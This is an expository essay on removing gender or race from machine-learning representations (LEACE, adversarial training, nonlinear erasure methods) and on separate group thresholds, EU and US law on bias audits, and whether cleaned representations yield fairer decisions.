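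Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that had hired on work experience alone. The women had about 5 years of experience on average and the men 11, so the employer had hired far more men. The women also tended to have longer hair, which had never affected hiring. When the researchers trained a classifier to equalise the hiring rates without access to gender, it favoured long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

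Lipton and colleagues found the same effect in the records of about 9,000 real applicants to a US master's programme in computer science, after simulating discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. The group-blind correction moved 43 applicants from admission to rejection, including five women whose features were more typical of men.

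LEACE can have this effect too. For the four applicants in the earlier example, its formula amounts to subtracting the gender signal from the skill score. The woman with a skill of 4 and a signal of 1 therefore ended up at 3. Another woman with the same skill but a signal of −1, like the men's, would end up at 5, because the formula adjusts each score according to the signal.

A correction of this kind may also create bad incentives. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that the correction favours applicants from subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those from male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. Although meant to help women, it therefore leaves women who enter machine learning worse off.

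If the other features reveal gender completely, the correction no longer applies to the wrong people. But a powerful enough algorithm can then reconstruct gender and apply any rule that an openly gender-based system could. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a classifier should be no less legally suspect than one that takes gender as an input.

### A threshold for each group

Lipton and colleagues' alternative is to use the attribute openly. A model estimates each applicant's probability of success, $p(x, z)$, from their features $x$ and group $z$. The employer then hires everyone for whom

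$$p(x, z) \ge t_z,$$

where $t_z$ is the threshold for that group. In this example, five women and five men apply for four jobs.

| Group | Estimated probabilities | Hired with one threshold, 0.65 | Hired with thresholds of 0.55 for women and 0.75 for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| Men | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.8 |

The employer hires 20% of the women and 60% of the men with a single threshold, but 40% of each with a separate threshold for each group. The expected number of successful employees falls only from 3.2 to 3.1. The order within each group stays the same, so no woman is passed over for a less promising woman. But the man with a 0.7 chance of success loses his place to a woman with a 0.6 chance, and he would have been hired if he were a woman.

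For any chosen pair of hiring rates, no rule is more accurate than hiring the people in each group who are most likely to succeed. Any other rule with the same rates would replace some of them with less promising members of the same group. This includes rules based on an edited representation. However, the argument assumes that the employer knows the true probabilities of success, which Lipton and colleagues acknowledge are hard to estimate from unrepresentative data.

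On the admissions data, the women's selection rate was 71.4% of the men's before any correction. The group-blind correction could raise this ratio to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with less than a 1% drop in accuracy. Only separate thresholds could reach the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires. On census income data, the group-blind method lowered the ratio from 31% to 29%, while separate thresholds with the same accuracy raised it to 52.9%.

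Thresholds also don't change the probability estimates, so it stays clear what the model is estimating. Lipton and colleagues think policymakers could debate a threshold more easily than the tuning parameters of a fairness algorithm.

### Group labels for audits in the European Union

Even a company that wants its model to ignore race needs to know people's race to check whether it does. In the earlier example, an auditor without gender labels would know that the recruiter's classifier had selected 55 people, but not that only 17 were women.

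The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of such labels by giving special protection to data about race or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other attributes. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The exception originally covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes hiring software. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced it with a broader one that also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. According to the regulation, bias can arise in these other systems too, for instance in tools that score applications for public permits.

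The new provision, the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, allows such processing only where it is strictly necessary, and under these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and no other party receives the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
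- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

Gender and age are not among the GDPR's special categories, so an audit for gender bias only has to meet the ordinary data protection rules.

The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers of high-risk systems will also have to look for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for those systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. For everyone else, Article 4a gives permission but imposes no duty. National Law Review reported that European data protection authorities had asked in January for the permission to stay narrow and clearly defined.

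Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so it seems to allow a company to use race labels to fit an edit such as LEACE and then delete the labels. Separate thresholds by race are harder to reconcile with the deletion requirement, because the company would need to know the race of every new applicant.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, including decisions based explicitly on a protected attribute and the deliberate use of a proxy. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group without adequate justification. For example, a strength test that excludes most women may be unlawful if the job doesn't require that strength.

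An employer that uses separate thresholds for each group to avoid disparate impact risks a claim of disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also prohibits different cutoff scores by race, sex, religion or national origin on employment-related tests, and a model's score for job applicants may well count as such a test. The most accurate way to equalize selection rates in employment may therefore be illegal. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions moved the law further towards ignoring group membership, although Wang and colleagues maintain that it doesn't necessarily prohibit algorithms that take differences between groups into account.

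During 2026, federal agencies largely stopped pursuing disparate impact. In June, the Transportation Department announced it was rescinding its disparate impact rule, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July, the Education Department decided to treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, arguing that disparate impact cases effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

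The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is the responsible agency in employment. By October, it had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). In December, it voted to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of companies report the demographics of their workforce (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*, 2026). Outsiders will therefore have less of the data they need to detect gaps between groups.

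An agency can't repeal Title VII, and private plaintiffs can still sue, as they have in the Workday case. But US employers now face less federal pressure to measure disparate impact, while the European Union has made it easier to collect the data needed to measure it.

### Erasure as a harm

Critics of removal also worry that if a model can no longer represent a group, it may leave that group out of the text it writes. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge when such an omission is harmful. The paper studies the outputs of language systems rather than concept erasure, and it excludes work on deleting information from a model's weights.

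They define erasure as an output giving less emphasis to something than a better alternative would. Establishing that erasure has occurred requires specifying six things. A possible example is a model's summary that mentions only "unfair hiring" when the article is about a company that rejected Black applicants because of their race.

| Component | In the example |
|---|---|
| Target: who or what disappears | The applicants' race and the racism they faced |
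| Object of analysis: where it disappears | The summary |
| Base knowledge: what the output should reflect | The article |
| Background conditions: the pattern one should not repeat | A history of playing down racism |
| Alternative: an output that repeats the pattern less | A summary that mentions race |
| De-emphasis: how the output differs from the alternative | It omits race |

Liu and colleagues cite research on similar omissions by people and institutions. One study found that companies avoided even the word "race" in their statements on racial injustice. Another described how the lists of blocked words that developers use to prevent harmful speech can also prevent discussion of race. An edit that removed race from every vector could have the same effect on a chatbot, though Liu and colleagues did not test one.

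The definition also limits the objection, because an omission counts as erasure only if people expect the output to reflect the missing information. Readers expect a summary to include the main facts of an article, but few people expect a score for a job application to reflect the applicant's race.

### The reply from supporters of removal

Supporters of removal can therefore accept that models should know about groups in general and still argue for removal in particular decisions. An edit like Karvonen and Marks's acts only while the model reads a CV, so at other times the same model can still explain the law on religious accommodation or summarise an article about racism.

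Auditing doesn't require the model to have the attribute either. An employer can keep race and gender in a separate file and use it only to compare outcomes. Dwork and colleagues themselves note that an auditor can certify fairness using data that the classifier doesn't have. Article 4a's limits on access and reuse fit this arrangement. Unlike separate thresholds, the arrangement also doesn't require the employer to apply different standards to a man and a woman with the same score.

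This reply does not answer the objection of Lipton and colleagues, because LEACE could still give two equally skilled women different scores even if it were used only in hiring. The problem arises when the groups differ on average in something relevant to the job, because the edit then also changes how the model represents it. The problem matters much less when the bias is a reaction to a name on otherwise identical CVs, as in most of Karvonen and Marks's tests.

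Some individual decisions also depend on the attribute. Suppose an applicant says they can't work on Friday afternoons because they attend prayers. A screening model without information about religion could not distinguish this from a wish for longer weekends, although only the prayers give the applicant a legal claim to accommodation.

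## Whether removal takes out the whole concept and leaves the rest intact

Both arguments for removal depend on the edit deleting the whole concept and nothing else. Critics say the standard methods leave part of the concept in place and also delete other information.

### What adversarial training leaves behind

Adversarial training can leave a concept in a representation even when the adversary can no longer predict it. Elazar and Goldberg trained a tweet-sentiment encoder against an adversary that tried to predict the author's race. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new classifier reached 59.7%.

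The pattern was the same for their other tasks and attributes.

| Task | Attribute | Leakage without adversary | Leakage with adversary | Task accuracy without adversary | Task accuracy with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

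Adversarial training removed more than half of the racial signal from the sentiment encoder, but hardly reduced the gender signal. Removal was probably incomplete because the encoder is trained only against the current adversary. When the adversary learns to use one cue, the encoder can learn to represent the information differently. A new classifier trained on the frozen encoder can then learn to detect what remains. Elazar and Goldberg tried much larger adversaries, gave the adversary up to five times its normal weight, and trained several at once. These changes helped somewhat, but none removed the attributes completely, and the two advise against relying on adversarial training to do so.

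In their 2019 paper *Lipstick on a Pig*, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found a similar problem in word vectors. After the edit by Bolukbasi and colleagues, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". But the edit had changed little about which other occupations "nurse" resembled. Words that people associate with women still lay near each other, and a classifier could still tell whether a word had leaned female or male before the edit.

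### What equal means leave behind

The proof for LEACE covers only linear probes. Suppose we have four biographies, two of women and two of men, and represent each with two features. The first feature is 1 if the biography mentions family and −1 if it doesn't, and the second is the same for sport. One woman's biography mentions both subjects and the other's mentions neither, so their vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The men's biographies each mention one of the two, so their vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

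Both groups have the mean (0, 0). By the equal-means theorem, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, and LEACE leaves the vectors unchanged. Yet the product of the two features is 1 for both women and −1 for both men. This pattern is called exclusive or, because the men have exactly one of the two features. A small neural network learns it easily, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear too.

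LEACE can leave traces of a concept in real vectors. Avitan and colleagues used it to remove three concepts, including gender, from the vectors of 13 language models. On average, a small neural network trained on the edited vectors still predicted the removed concept 18 to 19 percentage points better than always guessing the most common label.

The four biographies allow a perfect edit. Deleting the second feature leaves each group with one person at 1 and one at −1, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can tell the groups apart. The edit is linear, but finding it requires comparing the groups' whole distributions, not just their means.

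### Methods that aim at nonlinear removal

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for projections of this kind. Their method, LEOPARD, keeps a chosen number of dimensions and adjusts which ones until the groups' distributions match as closely as possible. To measure the mismatch, it uses a similarity score $k$ that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With $w$ and $w'$ for two randomly chosen women and $m$ and $m'$ for two men, the mismatch is

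$$\mathbb{E}[k(w, w')] + \mathbb{E}[k(m, m')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(w, m)].$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, because otherwise people resemble their own group more than the other group. The best version applies LEACE first, because matching alone sometimes left a difference between the means.

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains an encoder instead of a projection. It measures dependence by looking for a function of the vector that correlates with gender. In the four biographies, the product of the two features is such a function. If no function from a sufficiently rich family correlates with gender, the vector and gender are independent. Training reduces the correlation while keeping the new vectors related to the old ones and, where labels exist, to the profession. Between rounds of training, a second step rearranges the vectors so that the next encoder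 can more easily find the information worth keeping. On BERT's vectors, the best earlier methods stopped 8 to 14 points above chance, while Obliviator reached roughly chance.

The method that Simai and colleagues published in October 2026 also trains an encoder, together with a decoder trained to reconstruct the original vector. The decoder receives the person's gender separately, so the encoder's output doesn't need to include it, and training penalizes the encoder if it does. For the four biographies, the encoder could output just the first feature. The decoder could then recover the second by multiplying the first by 1 for a woman and −1 for a man.

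Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the encoder's output is independent of gender, no other encoder that meets the independence condition could retain more information. The proof assumes that everything in the vector apart from gender is statistically independent of gender. This assumption holds for the four biographies but not for the real ones, where gender is correlated with profession. In a simulation, small departures from independence did little harm. The theorem also describes an ideal solution, which training on a finite sample may not reach.

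All three methods have results on BERT's vectors for the biographies, where the gender figure comes from a new nonlinear classifier.

| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
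| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder of Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

Guessing gender gives 53.5% accuracy. The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the last three from Simai and colleagues, who trained different classifiers, so small differences between the two sets mean little. Still, the loss in profession accuracy from removing nearly all traces of gender seems to have fallen from about 15 points to about 6 within a year or so.

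How much removal harms the rest of the representation also depends on the model and the data. Akbari and colleagues found less harm for LLaMA and DeepSeek than for BERT, and they suggest that more capable models represent gender and profession more separately. With profession labels, removal from DeepSeek's vectors caused only a mild loss. Removal did more harm when they skewed the training data so that one racial group wrote most of the happy tweets. Removal is also more thorough in some cases than in others. Simai and colleagues report 81% accuracy for profession on LLaMA's vectors, but a classifier could still predict gender from the same vectors 63% of the time.

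LEOPARD did worse at removing race from representations of tweets. It lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting race from 88.0% to 57.2%, while two older nonlinear methods lowered it to 53.7% and preserved more of the information about sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of a projection, which has to delete many dimensions to remove a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly.

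### Keeping the edited vectors natural

Avitan and colleagues designed their method, MANCE, to remove a concept while limiting damage to other information. It repeatedly trains a small neural network to predict the concept, then moves each vector in the direction that most changes the prediction. This step could create a vector that no real text would produce, so MANCE finds the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors and keeps only the part of the step that runs along directions in which those neighbours vary. It also limits the step's length to a fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. Every eight rounds, it trains a new network from scratch, because the new one may detect traces of the concept that the old one missed.

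The strongest version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the groups' spread differs most. The vectors in the four-biography example have only two dimensions, so this step would delete everything, including the feature that is safe to keep. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions or more, so losing two usually matters little.

To compare removal methods fairly, Avitan and colleagues limited how much each could damage other information. For each of 39 combinations of language model and concept, they chose a second concept that should survive, such as profession when removing gender. They allowed a probe for this second concept to lose at most a fixed number of percentage points. They then measured how far above a majority guess a new nonlinear classifier could still predict the removed concept.

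| Method | Leakage, at most 1 point of damage | Tests within the limit | Leakage, at most 3 points of damage | Tests within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 |
| Nullspace projection | 14.1 | 38 | 13.8 | 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 4.0 | 39 |
| MANCE++ without the neighbour rule | 5.7 | 20 | 9.8 | 30 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 0.0 | 37 |

Each average covers only the tests in which the method stayed within the limit. At the limit of one point of damage, this leaves out six tests for MANCE++ and gives it a small advantage. The figures for Obliviator are uncertain, because another table in the same paper shows it within the limit in only 13 of the 39 tests. The comparison with and without the neighbour rule is more convincing. Without the rule, the method left more of the concept and did more damage.

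Gender was the hardest of the three concepts to remove because it is closely tied to profession. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of the 13 models when allowed one point of damage, and in 12 when allowed five. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was much easier, and linear methods had already removed it. A linear edit is therefore sometimes enough, but checking this requires a nonlinear classifier.

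MANCE took about eight minutes per run, compared with a few seconds for LEACE, and it has no guarantee. Avitan and colleagues say that they measured leakage with one kind of classifier and damage with a few chosen concepts, so a different classifier might detect more leakage, and tests on other concepts might show more damage. The adversary that scored 49.0% on the tweets is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

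### How removing gender can make a fair classifier unfair

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, make the most damaging objection to nullspace projection. The method deletes the direction a probe uses to predict gender, which is right only if the probe uses only gender features. Kumar and colleagues prove that when gender correlates with profession, a probe can also use profession features, even when the gender features alone allow perfect accuracy.

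When the probe is a support vector machine, the gap between the groups depends only on the people nearest the boundary. (Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on groups that a line can separate.) If profession happens to separate the men from the women among those few people, the probe's boundary tilts towards profession because that widens the gap.

Their illustration has one dimension for profession and one for gender. The table below uses invented numbers for six people. Surgeons have a profession score of 1 and nurses −1, while men have positive gender scores and women negative ones. A classifier that labels everyone with a positive profession score a surgeon is right about all six people without using gender.

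A probe could separate the men from the women by the sign of the gender score, which puts its boundary at a distance of 1 from the nearest people, a male surgeon at (1, 1) and a female nurse at (−1, −1). A probe that adds the two scores together also classifies everyone correctly, and its boundary is about 1.4 from the nearest person. The support vector machine maximizes this distance, so it uses the sum, and nullspace projection removes the direction (1, 1).

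| Person | Original scores (profession, gender) | After one round of nullspace projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.74, −0.57) |
| Male surgeon | (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.59, −0.46) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1.33, −1.03) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−0.74, 0.57) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −2) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.59, 0.46) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1.33, 1.03) |

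The same profession classifier now misclassifies the second male surgeon as a nurse and the second female nurse as a surgeon. It can't classify the two people at (0, 0), and it classifies only the female surgeon and the male nurse correctly. Before the edit, the three surgeons had the same profession score. Now their scores depend on their gender, so the edit has made a fair classifier unfair. A second round of projection would move all six people to the same point, and no classifier could then distinguish the surgeons from the nurses.

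Kumar and colleagues found both effects in real classifiers. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so it could not learn to use the concept. Then they ran nullspace projection on the vectors without retraining the classifier. A correct removal would therefore have changed nothing.

One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words like "nobody" and "never", which are common in contradictions. After removal, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance unless the data had no correlation between these words and contradiction. Two classifiers for tweets, with gender and race as the concepts, fell below 60% accuracy at every level of correlation except zero. In another test, on artificial text, accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded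 from these drops that the classifiers relied on the concept.

Stopping the removal early doesn't solve the problem. In the artificial text, the classifier detected number words such as "fifteen", and the concept to remove was sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80% of examples. Kumar and colleagues stopped the removal when the classifier's accuracy began to drop. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's output by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

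They also tested adversarial training. As a measure of how much a classifier relies on the concept, they used its accuracy on the examples that break the correlation, such as male nurses and female surgeons:

$$\psi = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the classifier}}{\text{accuracy of a classifier that ignores the concept}} \right|.$$

If the classifier gets 60% of these examples right and one that ignores gender would get 80%, $\psi$ is 0.25. Adversarial training lowered $\psi$ for the contradiction classifier, but not to zero, and made no significant difference for the tweets. When Kumar and colleagues applied adversarial training to a classifier that had ignored the concept, the classifier began to use the concept.

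Leakage above chance doesn't always show that removal failed. In these experiments, after adversarial training on the contradiction data, a probe's accuracy on the concept fell only to about the level that the contradiction label alone would give. The probe would be just as accurate if the concept's own features were gone and only the features for contradiction remained. Leakage does show failure in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, because they balanced their data so that sentiment gave no clue to race.

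### What LEACE repairs

Kumar and colleagues expected any probe-based method to fail in similar ways. LEACE, which appeared a year later, doesn't train a probe. It uses the group means, so every person's data affects the result, not only data from the few people nearest a boundary. It also finishes in one step, so it can't gradually damage the representation over repeated rounds.

As the last column of the table shows, the profession classifier is still right about all six people after LEACE. This agrees with the tests by Avitan and colleagues, in which LEACE lowered the score for the concept that should survive by more than one point in only one of 39 cases.

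But LEACE also changes the fair classifier's scores. The three surgeons had the same profession score before removal, and afterwards the woman has 1.33 and the men have 0.74 and 0.59. An employer who invited only people with a score above 1 would invite only the woman. Kumar and colleagues propose a basic test, which is that removal should never make a classifier use a concept it had ignored. LEACE fails that test here, though by less than nullspace projection does.

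It fails because profession is a proxy for gender in this group, where two of the three men are surgeons, compared with one of the three women. LEACE therefore has to change the profession scores, as it changed the skill scores of the four applicants. If LEACE were fitted on a sample in which men and women were surgeons equally often, it would change representations only along the gender dimension and leave profession as it was. But in the real population, where men are surgeons more often, a linear probe could then use the profession score to predict gender. Wherever the groups differ in profession, one has to choose between leaving profession intact and making gender unpredictable.

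Part of the dispute is over what counts as the concept. For Kumar and colleagues, removing gender successfully means deleting the features that would change if the person's gender changed, and keeping everything that only correlates with gender. Under LEACE, anything that helps a linear probe predict gender counts as part of the concept. Some newer methods deliberately preserve correlated information, which brings them closer to Kumar and colleagues' view.

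LEACE also leaves nonlinear information about gender in this example. No man has the same edited vector as any woman, so a nonlinear probe could still learn the gender of all six people.

Kumar and colleagues, like Lipton and colleagues, conclude that it may be better to leave the representation alone and impose fairness on the predictions. They consider this task better defined, and more relevant if the aim is a fair decision. They also suggest writing pairs of texts that differ only in the concept and training the classifier to represent both texts alike. If the pairs are good, this preserves the features relevant to the task, but it removes only the aspects of the concept that the pairs cover.

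### The least that perfect removal can cost

Even an ideal method has to lose something. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, work out how much. With $X$ for the original representation, $X'$ for the edited one and $Z$ for the concept, they show that if $X'$ contains no information about $Z$, then

$$I(X'; X) \le H(X \mid Z).$$

The left side is the information about the original vector that survives removal. The right side is the entropy of the original vector given the concept, which is the average number of bits needed to identify a person's vector if we already know their gender.

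The four biographies are equally likely, so it takes two bits to pick one out. Once the gender is known, only two candidates remain, and one bit is enough. Perfect removal can therefore keep at most one bit, and deleting the second feature keeps exactly one. In general, if the vectors fully reveal a person's gender and the groups are equally large, removal loses at least one bit, which is very little for a vector of 768 numbers.

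Chowdhury and colleagues show how to reach this limit when the groups' distributions are the same up to relabelling, so that every vector among the women has an equally common counterpart among the men. The edit then gives both counterparts the same new vector. If the women are instead split evenly between two vectors while nine in ten men share one vector, no relabelling makes the groups match. The edit then has to assign some people's new vectors at random, which destroys more information. Finding the best assignment is also computationally hard, so Chowdhury and colleagues use an approximation.

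A count of bits also doesn't measure whether an edit preserves meaning. If all the vectors are equally common, an edit can reach the limit by pairing women with men in any way and giving each pair the same vector, even if it pairs a female surgeon with a male rapper. An edit that is optimal by this measure could therefore produce vectors that are useless for predicting professions.

On artificial data, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues reached the limit only when the groups' distributions matched. LEACE and nullspace projection kept more information but leaked the concept, while two older nonlinear methods removed the concept but lost most of the other information. The theory assumes a finite set of possible vectors with known probabilities. For real vectors, the probabilities have to be estimated from a sample, which is difficult in high dimensions. The method still leaked less than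 its competitors when removing gender from word vectors and religion from the vectors of online comments, and it kept about as much information as the other nonlinear methods.

In the paper that introduced LEACE, Belrose and colleagues conjectured that there is no tractable, general way to remove a concept nonlinearly without destroying other information. Later methods haven't refuted this. MANCE has no guarantee, the proof by Simai and colleagues assumes that the rest of the representation is independent of the concept, and the method of Chowdhury and colleagues requires known distributions. But on the benchmarks researchers use, the damage to other information is now much smaller than the conjecture might suggest.

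### Removal without labels

All these methods require the gender or race of the people whose vectors are used to fit the edit, and companies often lack that information or may not collect it. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to do without it in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*. They used Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where many users describe themselves in an "About me" text. The model had to predict whether readers would find an answer helpful, regardless of who wrote it.

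Their method, H-SAL, turns each self-description into a vector, finds the directions in which the answer's vector covaries most with it, and deletes the top 50. The idea is that place names, job titles, qualifications and other details in a self-description hint at many attributes at once, so one edit could cover them all. For comparison, Shao and colleagues deleted 50 random directions, and ran the same kind of edit with labels for each attribute. The table shows the true-positive-rate gap between groups in percentage points, averaged over three language models.

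| Site and attribute | No edit | Random directions | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, country | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Stack Overflow, reputation | 8.6 | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| English, engagement on the site | 9.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Super User, gender | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 |

For country and reputation on Stack Overflow, the self-descriptions worked about as well as the labels or better. For gender on Super User, neither edit had much effect, and deleting random directions helped almost as much as H-SAL. The gender labels were guesses based on users' display names.

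H-SAL lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points, usually more than the edit with labels did, which deleted far fewer directions. These losses are larger than they seem, because guessing gives 50% and the unedited models scored only 54% to 71%. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%, erasing more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

Shao and colleagues measured gaps in the predictions but didn't report whether a new classifier could still recover the attributes. Their mathematics suggests it often could. They derive a bound on how closely two variables must correlate if both correlate with a third. It implies that even if self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.9 with an attribute, the answers' vectors could still have a correlation of up to 0.44 with the attribute after an edit made them uncorrelated with the self-descriptions. They also point out that variables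 in an exclusive-or pattern can have zero covariance and still depend on each other, so H-SAL would miss such a pattern, as LEACE does.

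## Whether a cleaned representation produces fairer decisions

Even if an edit removes gender from a representation, a classifier that uses the edited vectors may still treat women and men differently. Experiments on the biographies show that removing gender can make a classifier fairer, but that this benefit can easily disappear.

### The biographies after LEACE

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues took BERT's last-layer vector for each biography and trained a linear classifier to predict the profession. They compared the root mean square of the true-positive-rate gaps between women and men before and after removing gender from the vectors. They also measured the correlation between each profession's gap and its share of women. A correlation near 1 means the classifier favours women most in professions where women are already common, and men most where men are.

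| Vectors and classifier | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 | 0.867 |
| Cleaned vectors | 77.3% | 0.084 | 0.392 |
| Cleaned vectors, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 | not given |

The second row appears to describe the original classifier applied to the cleaned vectors. The gap fell by more than half, and accuracy fell by two points. Refitting the classifier on the cleaned vectors regained 0.8 points of accuracy but reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap.

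A company that edits its own model but leaves the last layer unchanged can hope for the result in the second row. The third row is more relevant to vendors who train their own classifiers, the case that early work on fair representations considered. In that row, removing the concept shrinks the gap by only a fifth.

These figures also don't show how the gap narrowed. The gap for surgeons shrinks if the classifier recognises more of the women or fewer of the men, and recognising fewer men helps nobody. Without a correlation for the refitted classifier, we can't tell whether the remaining gaps follow the old stereotypes or reverse them.

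### Why a refitted classifier can still show a gap

LEACE equalises the groups' average scores, but the true-positive-rate gap is the difference between the shares of female and male surgeons who score above the classifier's threshold. In this invented example, eight people each have a single score.

| Group | Surgeons' scores | Nurses' scores | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3, −1 | −1, −1 | 0 |
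| Men | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0 |

The group means are equal, so LEACE leaves the scores as they are. The most accurate rule is to label everyone with a positive score a surgeon. It mislabels only the female surgeon whose score is the same as the nurses', so it correctly labels both male surgeons but only one of the two female surgeons, a gap of 50 percentage points. Equalising the means separately within each profession wouldn't help, because the female and male surgeons already have the same mean score of 1.

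Gaps can also arise because women and men work in different professions. Suppose that 60% of the men and 30% of the women are surgeons and the rest are nurses, and that a linear score averages $s$ for surgeons and $n$ for nurses of either gender. The men's mean is $0.6s + 0.4n$ and the women's is $0.3s + 0.7n$, a difference of $0.3(s - n)$. LEACE makes the two means equal, so either the score no longer separates surgeons from nurses, or its average within at least one profession now differs by gender. The six surgeons and nurses in the previous section had the second problem.

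In work on medical images, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) distinguish between removing an attribute from the representation overall and removing it within each class. For the biographies, removing it within each class would guarantee equalized odds. Petersen and colleagues point out that the two kinds of removal imply standard measures of group fairness, but they question whether it is desirable to require that models not encode demographic attributes.

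Completely removing an attribute from a representation across the population as a whole can still leave error rates as unequal as possible between groups. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, call it a common misunderstanding that a representation without sensitive information makes predictions fair by every definition. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, talented students tend to study engineering in one group and finance in the other. Suppose that half of each group studies each subject, and that all the talented students, and nobody else, choose their group's favoured subject. A representation that contains only the subject then doesn't reveal a person's group. An employer that hires all the engineers satisfies demographic parity because it hires half of each group, but it hires every talented student from the first group and none from the second.

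In this example, the representation is also useless for finding talent, because half the engineers are talented and so are half the finance students. Shen and colleagues prove that fairness across several measures follows if the representation hides the group and also predicts the outcome well. They use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups assign to any region of the vector space. Let $\alpha$ be this distance between the two protected groups, and let $\beta$ be 1 minus the distance between people with positive and negative outcomes. Both are zero in the ideal case. For each of seven fairness measures, including demographic parity and equalized odds, they show that

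$$\text{unfairness} \le C \max(\alpha, \beta),$$

where $C$ depends on the measure, the groups' sizes and how common the outcome is in each. The bound covers tasks that nobody had in mind when cleaning the vectors. However, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can both be zero only if the outcome is equally common in the two groups, which is not the case for surgeons in the biographies.

### A new population or a second task

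The guarantees so far concern one fixed population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population, unless it is so uninformative that a classifier has to treat everyone alike. The proof uses the fact that any decision rule that accepts some people and rejects others must accept some people in one group and reject some in the other. In a population of only these people, the rule accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

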